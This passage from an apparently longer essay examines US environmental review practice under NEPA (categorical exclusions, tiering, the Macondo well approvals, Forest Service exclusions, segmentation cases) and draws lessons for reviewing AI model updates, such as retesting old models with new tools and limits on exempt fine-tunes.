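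Congress also limited how long agencies can rely on programmatic reviews, which cover a whole program of actions, without re-evaluating them. Under the rule, as described in the Department of War's procedures, the department may rely on such a review for five years if there is no substantial new information about the harm. After that, it may still use the review, but it must re-evaluate the analysis and its assumptions and briefly explain why they still hold.

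Tiering makes it tempting to put off a hard question and then never answer it. An agency can leave the question out of a broad review because it will know more about the site later. The staff who review the site can then skip the question because the broad review dealt with the subject. Something close to this happened with oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico.

### The reviews behind the Macondo well

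On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded and later sank in 4,992 feet of water off Louisiana. Its crew had been closing up Macondo, an exploratory well that BP planned to return to later. Eleven crew members died, and the well released a huge amount of oil. The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) had approved the drilling.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) describes a NEPA review at every stage, but each review relied too heavily on the ones before it.

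MMS completed two broad EISs in April 2007. One covered the national offshore leasing program for the next five years, and the other covered 11 planned lease sales in the western and central Gulf. In the second, MMS estimated a 69 to 86% chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more in the central Gulf over 40 years. Elsewhere in it, MMS called such spills "low-probability events". The two statements are compatible if "low-probability" refers to a single well, but a hurried reader could easily notice only the reassuring one.

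MMS also expected oil from a deepwater spill to break down before it reached the shore and to do "minimal" harm. It based this partly on the record of spills in US waters since 1964. In 1979, a Mexican well called Ixtoc I blew out and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. MMS discussed that spill's effects on wildlife but left it out of its probability estimates because the well was outside US waters.

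In October 2007, MMS wrote an EA for Lease Sale 206, which included the block where BP would drill the Macondo well. It reasoned that the EIS had already examined a sale "similar in size, nature, and potential level of development", so it looked only for new information. It found none and issued a finding of no *new* significant impact. The EIS had already described significant effects, so this finding did not mean that drilling would be harmless, and an Air Force planner could not have used the EIS to justify an exclusion for similar actions.

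BP then submitted its exploration plan. MMS approved the original plan and a revised version under an exclusion, after reviews dated March 4 and April 19, 2009. The second review was needed because BP had changed how far out the rig's anchors would lie. Reviewers checked for marine sanctuaries, shipwrecks and other fixed features nearby. They did not analyze a blowout or an oil spill, because MMS had done that at the lease-sale stage.

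But BP estimated in the plan that in the worst case the well could spill 162,000 barrels a day, a figure that was not in the earlier reviews. At that rate it would take about 90 minutes to spill 10,000 barrels, the higher of the two thresholds MMS had used to discuss large spills in 2007. Another office at MMS compared BP's estimate with the company's claim that it could handle 300,000 barrels a day, but none of this appeared in the NEPA documents.

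Finally, MMS approved four drilling permits under a second exclusion, which applied if an approved plan already described the well and the measures to reduce harm. It approved them on May 22, 2009, and on January 29, March 15 and April 15, 2010. The January permit listed the Deepwater Horizon as the replacement for a rig that a hurricane had damaged. MMS approved each of the last two permits on the day BP submitted it, the final one five days before the blowout.

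The permits therefore relied on a plan that MMS had approved under an exclusion, and the plan's reviewers had relied on the lease-sale documents. MMS knew more about the well at each step, but it did not reconsider how bad a spill could be.

### Warnings from 2000

Ten years earlier, MMS had identified gaps in its knowledge of deepwater blowouts. In a May 2000 EA on deepwater operations, it estimated that about 7 in every 1,000 wells had a blowout, counting wells at all depths. It warned that regaining control of a deepwater well could take 60 to 120 days, partly because few rigs could drill a relief well at such depths. It also recommended more research on the consequences of a deepwater blowout and on where the oil would go.

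When MMS finalized the EA, it decided that none of this research was urgent enough to delay decisions on individual projects. It called an accidental release of oil at the seabed "a very low-probability event" and noted that companies already had to take extensive precautions.

Some of the research did reach later reviews. Both 2007 EISs cited an experiment that released oil and gas at a depth of 844 meters off Norway and found that the oil would form a slick near the source. MMS concluded that ordinary cleanup methods would work. However, the Council on Environmental Quality lists three other relevant studies, from 2002 and 2005, that MMS did not incorporate into the 2007 documents. The EA had also proposed evaluating certain measures to prevent and contain spills, but these did not appear in the EISs, the lease-sale EA, the lease conditions or the exclusion reviews.

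According to the EA, there had been no major blowout in the deepwater Gulf, where companies had started 901 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water by 1995. By the same calculation as for the 60 clean safety reviews, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one major blowout in 300 wells. At that rate, about nine of the roughly 2,850 additional deepwater wells drilled by 2010 would have had one. The true rate may have been much lower, but the clean record was no reason to treat a disaster as unforeseeable, especially as the later wells were often more complex.

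### An exclusion from 1986

The Council on Environmental Quality traces the two exclusions to 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling was common. Companies had drilled at least 330 deepwater wells in the Gulf by 1986 and 3,754 by 2010, so roughly nine in ten were drilled after MMS had settled what the exclusion would cover.

The exclusion for exploration plans did not apply to facilities in "relatively untested deepwater" or to those using "new or unusual technology", but it did not specify a depth or a technology. Each new well made deep water seem less "untested", even as companies moved into deeper water with more complicated equipment. If the exclusion had covered only water up to 1,500 feet deep, for example, MMS would have had to write an EA for Macondo or change the number and explain why.

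A five-year limit on programmatic reviews would have made no difference, because the two EISs were three years old when the well blew out. The exclusion was about 24 years old. If CEQ's later seven-year rule had applied from the start, MMS would have had to re-examine the exclusion by 1993, and again by 2000 and 2007.

### Reforms after the spill

The Council on Environmental Quality considered tiering a legitimate way to avoid repetition and did not ask the Interior Department to give it up. It recommended that staff review each deepwater project carefully, with information about the site where appropriate. It also wanted them to carry important data and promised safeguards from one document to the next, and to analyze catastrophic spills even if they are unlikely. The council recommended re-examining the two exclusions and supported changing the law that gave the department only 30 days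 to decide on an exploration plan. That deadline must have made exclusions attractive, since it left very little time to write an EA.

The department committed to using these recommendations as it reorganized the renamed MMS. In June 2010, it had already ordered companies to submit blowout and worst-case scenarios with their plans and withdrawn a 2008 notice that let them provide less information. It also expected to write EAs for deepwater exploration plans for the foreseeable future.

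An EA might not have prevented the accident, since MMS could have written a thorough one and still approved the same well. The blowout began with a failed cement seal and a pressure test that the crew misread, and environmental reviewers do not normally check either. The council did not judge whether MMS's individual analyses were adequate, so its report doesn't show what a better analysis would have found.

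There is a better case that a fuller review would have improved the response. BP took 87 days to stop the flow, well within the range MMS had given in 2000 for regaining control of a deepwater well. MMS also had BP's worst-case estimate of 162,000 barrels a day, in a document written nine years later. If reviewers had multiplied that estimate by 60 days, the low end of the range, they would have got nearly 10 million barrels, and might then have asked whether anyone had equipment that could cap a well at that depth.

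The successor agency, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, still prepares EAs for exploration plans. On May 11, 2026 it issued one for a Shell plan, *Site-Specific Environmental Assessment of Exploration Plan No. N-10269* (2026), which lists a separate analysis of a catastrophic spill among its related documents. The agency still has exclusions for other offshore work. CE Explorer's *Categorical Exclusion (CE)* page, part of a federal search tool, shows one that covers geological surveys but not deep test holes or explosives. Staff can check those limits far more easily than they could decide whether deep water was "relatively untested".

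At the same time, the Interior Department has cut back the broad reviews. In November 2025 it decided to skip NEPA analysis for its next five-year leasing plan, which proposes 34 sales between 2026 and 2031. Every such plan since 1980 had referred to a NEPA analysis, but the department now considers the analysis discretionary (E&E News, *Interior skips NEPA analysis for offshore drilling expansion*). That month it also said that NEPA does not apply to dozens of lease sales that Congress had ordered in July (Webb and Stevenson, 2025, *Interior*).

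For drilling in the Gulf, the agency can still tier to a programmatic EIS published on August 29, 2025. OE Digital's *BOEM Reaffirms Gulf Lease Sales 259 and 261* describes it as a framework for later reviews of plans, permits and individual sites. Under the five-year rule, the agency could rely on it until August 2030 without a formal re-evaluation, unless substantial new information appears. Reviews of individual wells, which were the weakest reviews in 2010, now matter more because fewer broad reviews precede them.

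### What "similar" has to specify

MMS was right that Lease Sale 206 resembled the sales in its EIS. They were similar in size and in how much drilling they would lead to, but the danger at Macondo came from how much oil could escape from a single well and how hard it would be to stop. An exclusion for similar actions has to name the features that determine the risk. For a fine-tune, the number of training examples is a poor measure of similarity, because a small set can teach a dangerous skill and a large one may only change the model's tone. It would be better to compare what the model can do before and after the fine-tune.

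The *setting* needs its own comparison, as the Air Force recognized. A model's setting includes the tools it can use, the people who have access to it and the filters around it. A model may be fairly safe answering questions in a chat window, but it is not safe with the passwords to a company's servers. A developer that gives it those passwords should not be able to rely on a review of the chat version, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

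A developer should also have to identify the evidence, as an Air Force office does on Form 813. Citing a review that dealt with the right subject isn't enough. MMS's documents discussed oil spills at length, but not a spill of 162,000 barrels a day. Similarly, a review might cover cyberattacks by testing whether a model can explain a known software flaw. That test gives little evidence about whether the model can break into a network on its own, so a developer could not use it to show that an update is safe in that respect.

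The *age* of an assessment is harder to deal with, because an assessment can become outdated even if the model never changes. Suppose that in January reviewers give a model 20 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each and no way to run code, and it completes two. In September the developer fine-tunes it to be more polite and cites the January review. By then users can connect the model to software that runs code, and testers have learned to let it correct its own mistakes. When testers repeat the tasks with both changes, the January version and the polite version each complete 11.

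The update has made no difference, so comparing the two versions under the new conditions would show nothing wrong, even though the January result no longer describes either of them. To notice this, the developer has to retest the *old* model with the new tools and methods, as well as compare the new model with it.

Five years would be far too long for a developer to wait before retesting. A developer could keep the structure of the NEPA rule but shorten the period to a few months, and retest sooner if a major new tool or testing method appears. A fixed deadline is still useful because it applies even if nobody notices that circumstances have changed. An Army exclusion for research in enclosed facilities works similarly. Staff must write a record if the work involves a hazardous material that the facility has not used in the past five years, so they can't rely on older experience.

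## How exclusions widened after 1978

Agencies and Congress usually revise exclusions over time, and since 1978 they have generally widened them. CEQ now counts over 2,000 exclusions at more than 80 agencies. The exclusion that covered the Macondo well was an exception, staying the same for about 24 years while drilling changed.

That total is a poor guide to how much agencies exempt, because many agencies have their own exclusions for the same activity, such as buying office furniture, and one broad exclusion can cover more projects than 50 narrow ones. The history of a single agency's list is more informative.

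### The Forest Service's list

The Forest Service manages about 193 million acres of national forest and grassland. Around 1980 its list of exclusions had five entries, and none covered timber sales. *Circumventing the National Environmental Policy Act* (Moriarty, 2004) traces the list up to 2003, and *Swallowing the Rule* (Curry) continues to November 2020.

| Year | What the Forest Service excluded | Limit |
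|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Internal reorganization, funding and scheduling, routine maintenance, studies, emergencies | – |
| 1981 | Gathering firewood, siting beehives, floating on rivers | – |
| 1985 | Small timber harvests, support buildings, land transfers | Under 10 acres per harvest (as of 1989) |
| 2003 | Cutting to prevent fires | 1,000 acres |
| 2003 | Salvage of dead or dying trees | 250 acres |
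| 2003 | Other harvests of live trees | 70 acres |
| 2007 | Oil and gas exploration | Four drilling sites, one mile of new road |
| 2020 | Restoration projects, including logging | 2,800 acres |

By 2021 the Forest Service had 33 exclusions, not counting those written by Congress. The 2,800-acre limit is about 4.4 square miles, or 280 times the size of a small harvest in the 1989 rules. That ratio overstates the change, because thinning a forest to restore it is different from clearing it, but the limit still allows logging over a large area without an EA.

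Exclusions have also been restricted. The Ninth Circuit blocked the 1,000-acre exclusion in *Sierra Club v. Bosworth*, and in 1987 the Forest Service tightened the limit on small harvests. Some additions had environmental aims. In 2013 the agency added three exclusions for restoring streams, soils and landscapes, although several commenters thought the wording was broad enough to cover other work.

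### Looser definitions

CEQ can widen exclusions at every agency by changing its general advice. In 1983 it told agencies that they had been too restrictive in defining exclusions, citing an Environmental Law Institute report that found an inefficiently high number of assessments ended in a finding of no significant impact (FONSI). Earlier exclusions had named specific actions, but CEQ now encouraged agencies to use "broadly defined criteria" and give examples. Moriarty regards this as the turning point. Two years later, the Forest Service added timber harvests to its exclusions.

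In 2020 CEQ rewrote the definition of a categorical exclusion, dropping cumulative effects and adding the word "normally". Congress did the same in 2023. CEQ tightened its rules in 2024 by requiring evidence that a category had no significant effect "individually or in the aggregate", as the Congressional Research Service notes. That requirement ended in April 2025, along with the rest of CEQ's regulations.

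CEQ loosened its approach under Republican presidents in 1983, 2020 and 2025, and tightened it under Democratic ones in 2010 and 2024. The 2023 statute, which President Biden signed, is an exception to this pattern. Evidence about the effects of logging or road repair does not change with elections, so experience with excluded projects was probably not the main reason for these changes.

### Higher limits

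The easiest part of an exclusion to change is its numerical limit. In 1992 the Forest Service excluded minor private uses of its land that took up less than five acres, and in 2020 it raised the limit to 20. In 2009 Congress excluded projects around Lake Tahoe that cleared wildfire fuel on up to 5,000 acres, and in 2016 it doubled the limit to 10,000. The 2009 exclusion also prohibited new permanent roads and required a check for extraordinary circumstances, but the text of the 2016 exclusion mentions neither.

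For national forests in general, Congress set a limit of 3,000 acres for projects against insects and disease in 2014 and for wildfire projects in 2018. Later in 2018 it ordered an exclusion of up to 4,500 acres for improving sage grouse and mule deer habitat.

Some exclusions have dollar limits. One once applied to certain road and transit projects that received less than $5 million in federal money. Congress tied this limit to inflation in 2015, which kept its real value roughly constant, and reset it at $6 million in 2021. In 2024 Congress gave airports an exclusion with the same limit, although an airport project might cause harm even if a road project of the same cost would not.

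These limits were in force in April 2025 and may have changed since. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to Biomass Magazine's *Trump signs bill implementing major reforms to federal permitting process* (2026). CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls the act the biggest overhaul in decades of the process for approving federal energy and infrastructure projects. Brown (2026) reports in *Congress backs divisive reform to foundational environmental laws* that critics fear for endangered species, tribes and public involvement.

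### Defining an action by its expected impact

Anyone with a work order can check whether a job consists of repaving a road, but it is much harder to check whether a job would do no more harm than repaving, because somebody first has to estimate the harm, which is the purpose of an environmental assessment (EA).

The Forest Service tried this kind of definition in 1985, letting local officials exclude an unlisted action if they concluded that it would have "no more environmental impact" than the listed examples. *Defining NEPA Out of Existence* (Scott, 1991) calls this "case-by-case" categorical exclusion, an oxymoron that was already in use. No other federal agency had anything like it, and lawyers at the Department of Agriculture, the Forest Service's parent department, repeatedly warned that it was illegal.

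The worst example in Scott's account is from the Coconino National Forest in Arizona. In 1989 its managers used the procedure to exclude a new seven-year schedule of timber sales, which added about 70 million board feet to the planned harvest. (A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick.) That was about 700 times the limit for a single excluded harvest, which was then 100,000 board feet. The managers argued that they would study each sale separately later. But critics were mainly concerned about the number of sales and how soon loggers would return to the same places, which a study of one sale would largely miss.

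A regional official rejected appeals against the Coconino schedule from environmentalists and the state wildlife agency. A few months later, the same region found merit in a timber company's appeal against the use of the procedure in a neighboring forest, where the new schedule reduced logging. The Forest Service eventually shelved the Coconino schedule, and its own 1990 monitoring report supported most of the critics' objections.

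Scott had worked on these issues for the Arizona wildlife agency, which was a party to the dispute, but also reports evidence on the other side. Environmental groups in Colorado and Wyoming had few complaints about how officials there used the procedure, and objectionable uses seemed to be declining in the Pacific Northwest. By 1991 the Forest Service planned to abandon the procedure and add to its list of specific exclusions instead.

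### Borrowing another agency's exclusion

Section 109 of NEPA, which Congress added in 2023, lets an agency adopt an exclusion from another agency's list. The adopting agency must identify an exclusion that covers the kind of action it plans to take, consult the agency that created the exclusion about whether the adoption is appropriate, tell the public which exclusion it plans to use, and document the adoption. The Department of Homeland Security adopted several Department of Energy exclusions this way in July 2024.

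An agency that borrows another's exclusion does not have to gather its own evidence. This is reasonable if both agencies do the same thing in similar places. A new roof on an office, for example, has much the same effect whichever department owns the building. Borrowing is riskier if the original evidence depended on the first agency's staff, sites or safeguards.

The four steps also don't cover what happens if the first agency later drops the exclusion, so an agency that adopted it may apparently keep using it. Suppose the Department of Energy created an exclusion for a type of battery, ten agencies adopted it, and the department then withdrew it after a series of fires. Each of those agencies would have to decide separately whether to withdraw it too.

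### Exclusions written by Congress

Congress can write an exclusion into law itself or order an agency to create one. An agency under such an order still has to show that the actions normally do no significant harm, which takes about two years on average. Some orders never produce an exclusion. In 1995 Congress asked for exclusions covering certain improvements to transportation projects. Two agencies proposed some in 2000 but withdrew the proposal in 2002 because the comments varied so much. They never created any, and Congress repealed the instruction in 2012.

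An exclusion that Congress writes applies immediately and does not have to meet the "normally" test. In 2003, Congress excluded forestry experiments of up to 1,000 acres and stated that the Forest Service did not need to make any finding about whether they would have significant effects. An agency generally can't narrow such an exclusion, even if it finds that the excluded projects do harm, and it may not be able to withhold the exclusion in extraordinary circumstances.

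Congress sometimes uses this power to speed up large projects. In the Building Chips in America Act, it created a categorical exclusion for federal funding of some semiconductor factory expansions, as long as neither the developed acreage nor the supporting infrastructure more than doubled. Senator Mark Kelly, a sponsor, argued that reviews would delay factories without meaningfully improving environmental protection. He may have been right, but his argument was about the value of the reviews, and Congress did not have to produce evidence that doubling a factory is normally harmless.

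Congress has also set some limits that agencies left out of their own exclusions. The 2003 law capped the total area of excluded experiments at 250,000 acres and did not allow similar ones next to each other. The Forest Service's fire-prevention exclusion from the same year had no comparable limits, which was one of the court's objections in *Bosworth*. In 2004, Congress excluded decisions to continue grazing on Forest Service land, but the exclusion covered at most 900 areas and expired after three years. A total cap or an expiry date works even if nobody notices a problem, as does a fixed deadline for retesting an AI model.

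### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission started with 18 exclusions in 1984 and has amended the list many times since. It drew on experience to widen the list in a new rule that took effect on April 29 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026).

One new exclusion covers approvals of cask designs for storing spent nuclear fuel. Between 2010 and 2021 the commission wrote about 125 EAs for new, changed or renewed designs, and every one ended in a FONSI. It reached similar results in 51 assessments of changes to fire protection, emergency planning or physical security, 44 of extended deadlines, and 30 of funding for dismantling nuclear sites. In total, the commission found no significant effect in about 250 assessments.

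By the same calculation as for the 60 clean safety reviews, 125 clean assessments are compatible with a rate of significant harm of up to about 2.4%. But the commission does not rely on the count alone. It exempted itself only from the environmental assessments, and it still reviews the safety of every cask design.

The evidence is weaker for some parts of the rule. The commission added cybersecurity and quality assurance to the exclusion for fire protection and security, although the 51 assessments covered neither. It argued that such changes mostly affect what happens inside buildings. It also extended an exclusion for inspection requirements from reactors to other nuclear facilities because, it said, the activities are substantially similar. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on a series of past cases.

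The commission also narrowed some of its plans. In 2021 it asked for comments on a longer list of possible exclusions and received more than 2,300 submissions, most of them identical and about 20 distinct. After reading them, it dropped four exclusions from the list, including some for methods of disposing of radioactive waste. It also removed two old exclusions it no longer needed.

In several exclusions, the commission replaced the condition that an action have "no significant construction impact" with a requirement that any digging stay within previously disturbed areas. Staff can check the new requirement against a site survey without judging what counts as significant. The Forest Service had moved in the opposite direction in 1985.

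### Is widening abuse or learning?

Scott, Moriarty and Curry all argue that the Forest Service used exclusions to escape scrutiny. Scott points out that a case-by-case exclusion eventually required about as much writing as an EA, so using one mainly let officials avoid public involvement. Moriarty adds that exclusions leave a thin written record, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge a decision. Curry argues that the rapid growth of exclusions has made the process prone to abuse and reduced public trust in it, but does not consider them incompatible with NEPA or want to abolish them.

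Defenders of exclusions have a good answer to part of this criticism. If an agency has assessed the same kind of action 125 times and always reached the same conclusion, it will learn very little from the next assessment, and its staff could be studying something riskier. Curry reports that the Forest Service takes an average of 105 days to apply an exclusion, just over a year to complete an environmental assessment, and 882 days to complete an environmental impact statement. Waiting another year to thin a forest full of dead trees can also harm the environment if the forest burns first.

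Neither side has much evidence about results. The Forest Service made 33,976 NEPA decisions between 2005 and 2018, and 82.3% of them used exclusions. Its annual use of exclusions peaked during that period and then fell, even though it had added new categories. Only 12.5% of the exclusions were for managing vegetation, which includes logging, or about 3,500 projects at 250 a year. The largest share, 44.4%, went to permits for special uses of forest land. These figures don't support the idea that a longer list leads to ever more exemptions. But they are counts of projects, not acres, so the excluded area could have grown while the number of projects fell.

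The defenders also lack evidence that the Forest Service used the time it saved to study riskier projects more carefully. The difference in days shows only that exclusions are faster, and an agency with a shrinking budget might instead do less work overall.

To settle the argument, somebody would have to visit a sample of excluded projects and compare their damage with that of similar projects that had an environmental assessment. None of the three critics did this. The closest comparison involves the oil and gas exclusions that Congress created in 2005. The Congressional Research Service cites research by Mark Capone and John Ruple, who found that excluded projects disturbed more land per well than assessed ones. This suggests that reviews can limit damage, though the two groups of wells may have differed in other ways.

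The critics' objection about public involvement is better supported, but the reviews that exclusions replace may now involve the public less than they did. In April 2026 the Department of Agriculture finalized new NEPA rules. According to the Center for Biological Diversity, which opposes the rules, they eliminate decades-old requirements for public participation in reviews of forest projects (*Trump Administration Shuts Public Out of National Forest Projects, Wildlife Killings*, 2026). If the center is right, the public loses less when the Forest Service chooses an exclusion over an EA, because people might not have been able to comment on the EA either.

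Whether a wider exclusion reflects learning or abuse therefore depends on how it was widened. The exclusion for cask designs mostly reflects learning, because the commission assessed actions of that kind before exempting them. The Coconino schedule was an abuse. When a definition changes after an election, or Congress writes an exclusion to speed up a favored industry, the result may be good policy, but it is not evidence that anyone has learned the actions are harmless.

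### Do broad exclusions lead to more lawsuits?

Moriarty argues that broad exclusions don't save agencies work. A narrow exclusion, such as one for replacing road signs, leaves little to dispute. But if an agency excludes all "minor" uses of forest land, it has to look for extraordinary circumstances every time, and an opponent who had no chance to comment can usually find something the agency missed. Agencies then write more to protect themselves in court, until using the exclusion takes nearly as much work as preparing an environmental assessment.

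What applicants paid offers some support for this. One ski resort said each exclusion it needed to replace a chairlift cost $40,000. At the time, a small environmental assessment typically cost between $5,000 and $20,000. The resort's exclusions may have been unusually expensive, since applicants with ordinary bills have less reason to complain about them.

Moriarty's evidence about lawsuits comes from two cases, both about exclusions for minor uses of forest land. In *Riverhawks v. Zepeda* (2002), the Forest Service had renewed permits for commercial motorboats on a protected river in Oregon. It lost, largely because it had acknowledged in its own documents that the boats might affect turtles and were likely to harm protected species. In *Utah Environmental Congress v. United States Forest Service* (2001), the agency had approved a gathering of 250 to 350 people who would ride all-terrain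 vehicles through a forest. It had begun an EA but could not finish it before the event, so it used an exclusion. It won because there was no evidence that the event might do significant harm.

Moriarty objects that the court in Utah rewarded the agency for not investigating. A test that asks only whether harm is "likely" does the same.

But two cases can't show that broad exclusions attract more lawsuits than narrow ones. That would require the rate of lawsuits per use for each kind, which Moriarty does not give. The title of the study behind Curry's figures, by Forrest Fleischman and colleagues, describes the Forest Service's reviews as "rarely litigated". Fear of lawsuits could still lead officials to write defensively, and many agencies told a federal task force in 2003 that they documented exclusions partly for this reason.

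Moriarty proposes that agencies either go back to naming specific actions, as they did before 1983, or support each broad exclusion with a full environmental impact statement on the combined effect of all the actions it would cover. Either change would require environmental assessments (EAs) for more projects, but Moriarty expects agencies to save more by avoiding lawsuits than they would spend on the extra EAs. That is hard to judge without figures on lawsuits.

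### Raising a limit on exempt training compute

Suppose an AI developer exempts any fine-tune that uses up to 1% of the computing power used to train the reference model. The developer doubles the limit after every 60 uneventful updates, so after five increases it is 32%. Every update in each run was below the old limit, so the developer has learned little about updates above it, even though each increase appears to be based on experience. If nobody fully reviewed the exempt updates, "uneventful" may only mean that nobody noticed a problem. Before raising the limit from 1% to 2%, the developer should complete full safety reviews of a good number of updates between 1% and 2%.

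## How large projects are approved in small parts

A size limit on an exclusion works only if nobody can divide a bigger project to fit under it. The Forest Service's exclusion for restoration projects covers up to 2,800 acres. A forest manager who wants to thin 8,400 acres could plan three projects of 2,800 acres each and write no environmental assessment (EA) for any of them, although mud from all three might wash into the same streams.

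Lawyers call it *segmentation* when an agency approves a large project in small parts. Dividing work is often proper, since an agency can't review everything it will do in the next 30 years at once and usually doesn't know what that will be. Courts therefore need a way to distinguish one project that an agency has split up from separate projects that are merely near each other.

### *Thomas v. Peterson*: a logging road reviewed without the logging

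In the 1980s the Forest Service planned a road into the Jersey Jack area of the Nezperce National Forest in Idaho. It assessed the road by itself and issued a finding of no significant impact. Then it wrote a separate environmental assessment for each of two timber sales that would use the road. According to a summary of *Thomas v. Peterson* by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, neither of these assessments analyzed the combined effects of the sales or the road.

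The Ninth Circuit ruled in 1985 that the Forest Service had to study the road and the timber sales together in one environmental impact statement (EIS). The court relied on CEQ's definition of *connected actions*. Two actions were connected if one automatically triggered the other, if one could not go ahead without the other, or if both were parts of a larger action that justified them. The loggers needed the road, and the Forest Service would not have built it without the logging. The agency's own files supported this, because a regional official had written that upcoming sales depended on finishing parts of the road early.

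Courts usually decide whether actions are connected by looking for *independent utility* (Schultz 2012, *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA and Its Interpretation*). An action has it if it would be worth doing even if the other action never happened. A road that leads only to uncut timber fails this test, but one that also served a town would probably pass, even if most of the traffic were logging trucks.

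### *Delaware Riverkeeper*: four upgrades to one pipeline

In May 2012 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, let the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company build its Northeast Upgrade Project. In a court opinion on the project, Edwards (2014) describes it as five new segments of pipe, totaling about 40 miles, on the eastern leg of a longer pipeline called the 300 Line. The company was upgrading the rest of that leg in three other projects around the same time, but FERC did not consider them in its review.

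FERC argued that each project increased the pipeline's capacity by a measurable amount, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Comm'n* (2014). This was an argument from independent utility, and the federal appeals court in Washington, DC rejected it. A law firm's memo, *D.C. Circuit to FERC*, reports two of the court's reasons. The company's intention to upgrade the whole eastern leg was evident by the time FERC approved the project, and none of the four projects had a logical end point. A highway between two cities has logical end points, but the court saw no similar reason for where one stretch of new pipe ended and the next began.

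In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, the court also faulted FERC for not properly analyzing the cumulative effects of the four upgrades. Judge Brown agreed with that part of the ruling but would not have ruled on segmentation. She reasoned that several of the upgrades were already complete, so in practice the court could achieve no more than a more thorough analysis of their combined effects. Her objection applies to many segmentation cases, because segmentation often becomes clear only when most of the parts are finished.

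### Independent actions with a combined effect

An agency may have to add up the effects of several actions even if each has independent utility. Schultz describes *Native Ecosystems Council v. Dombeck* (2002), a case about the Gallatin National Forest in Montana. The Forest Service had limited road density in the forest, then amended those limits for a number of planned timber sales.

The Ninth Circuit found that the amendments had independent utility and were not part of a comprehensive plan, so the Forest Service did not have to cover them all in one environmental impact statement. But in its environmental assessment for a single sale, the agency still had to consider the amendments together, across the whole forest. Otherwise, the court reasoned, it could keep amending its limits "piecemeal" without ever evaluating the amendments' combined effect. The agency objected that the sales were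 far apart, but the court replied that the agency itself had chosen to set the limits for the forest as a whole.

This is probably the closest precedent for model updates. A developer might set a limit on a model's dangerous skills and then allow a small exception for a coding update, another for a science update and a third for a new tool. No one planned the three together, and each is useful without the others, but they all use up the same margin of safety.

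The court in *Native Ecosystems* also pointed out that agencies wrote about 45,000 environmental assessments a year and only about 450 environmental impact statements. If agencies considered combined effects only in the impact statements, they would miss most of those effects.

Schultz gives another reason to add up combined effects early. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), two agencies had issued oil and gas leases in the Flathead and Gallatin forests before companies had proposed specific wells. The Ninth Circuit held that the agencies could not approve some leases and write an EIS later, because the combined effects might become significant without the agencies noticing.

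### Who adds up the effects of excluded projects?

In these cases, an agency had assessed the project or should have. Courts have required much less of agencies when an exclusion applies. In *Colorado Wild v. US Forest Service* (2006), environmental groups challenged the exclusion for salvaging dead and dying trees on up to 250 acres. They feared that the Forest Service would split larger projects to fit under that limit, and cited many instances where it had. Schultz reports that the Tenth Circuit appeals court felt it had no choice but to trust the agency to obey the law.

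The limit in that exclusion was already generous. The Forest Service based it on the average size of the past salvage projects it had reviewed, but a few large ones, including one of 9,000 acres, raised the average. The median project covered 50 acres. The court deferred to the agency's method.

In another 2006 case, *Utah Environmental Congress v. Bosworth*, the same court held that the Forest Service did not need to analyze the cumulative effects of an excluded project. The agency should already have done so when it created the exclusion, and repeating the work for each project would defeat the exclusion's purpose. The check for extraordinary circumstances would catch any problem with a particular project.

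This division of labor is sensible if the agency adds up the cumulative effects when it creates the exclusion. In *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* the Forest Service had not done so, and CEQ no longer asks agencies to. An agency could therefore omit cumulative effects when it creates the exclusion, then omit them again for each project because the courts assume it already considered them. Schultz reports that several authors call this a "shell game", and something similar happened in the reviews for the Macondo well.

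Some agencies, including NIST, still list combined effects among their extraordinary circumstances. But the person who has to assess those effects is checking one 250-acre project and may know little about the 30 others nearby.

### *Seven County* and the loss of CEQ's definitions

CEQ's definitions of connected actions and cumulative effects disappeared with the rest of its regulations, but the ideas are older. Schultz traces them to a 1975 case about dumping waste off the coast of Connecticut and to *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). In *Kleppe*, the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may have to study several proposals in one EIS if they are pending at the same time and would jointly affect the same region. That duty is narrower than the duty in CEQ's regulations, because it covers only actual proposals and the agency defines the region. Agencies can keep a stricter rule in their own procedures,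 as the Department of Energy does.

The Supreme Court weakened the case law further on May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Board's EIS was more than 3,600 pages long, but the appeals court in Washington, D.C., found it inadequate, partly because the Board had not fully analyzed the extra drilling in the basin and the extra refining elsewhere that the railroad might cause.

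The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. The majority held that NEPA does not require an agency to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, even if it can foresee them. It also held that judges should defer to the agency on how far its review should extend. It added that a gap in an EIS does not necessarily justify canceling a project, unless there is reason to think the agency would have decided differently.

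*Seven County* concerned the indirect effects of one railroad, not segmentation, and the Board had no authority over drilling or refining. In *Thomas*, the Forest Service controlled both the road and the timber sales, and neither made sense without the other, so a court would probably reach the same result today. The ruling in *Delaware Riverkeeper* is less secure because, although FERC had authority over all four upgrades, a judge would now have to give more weight to the agency's view that they were separate projects. The ruling in *Native Ecosystems* is weaker still because it depended on CEQ's former requirement to analyze cumulative effects.

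### Combining two exclusions

A project that is too large or too varied for one exclusion may fit under two. In *Friends of the Inyo v. US Forest Service* (2024), a mining company wanted to explore for gold in the Inyo National Forest in California. It would drill for less than a year and then spend up to three years restoring the site. The Forest Service used two exclusions, neither of which covered both phases. It applied one for mineral exploration lasting a year or less to the drilling, and one for improving habitat to the restoration.

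The Ninth Circuit held that the Forest Service could not combine two exclusions to approve a project that neither would cover alone. The agency had determined that each category was normally harmless, but had never determined this for the two combined. The result is a little odd here, since the second phase consisted of repairing the damage from the first. A company that promised less restoration might have needed only one exclusion. The principle makes more sense when both phases do harm, such as building a road and then spraying herbicide beside it.

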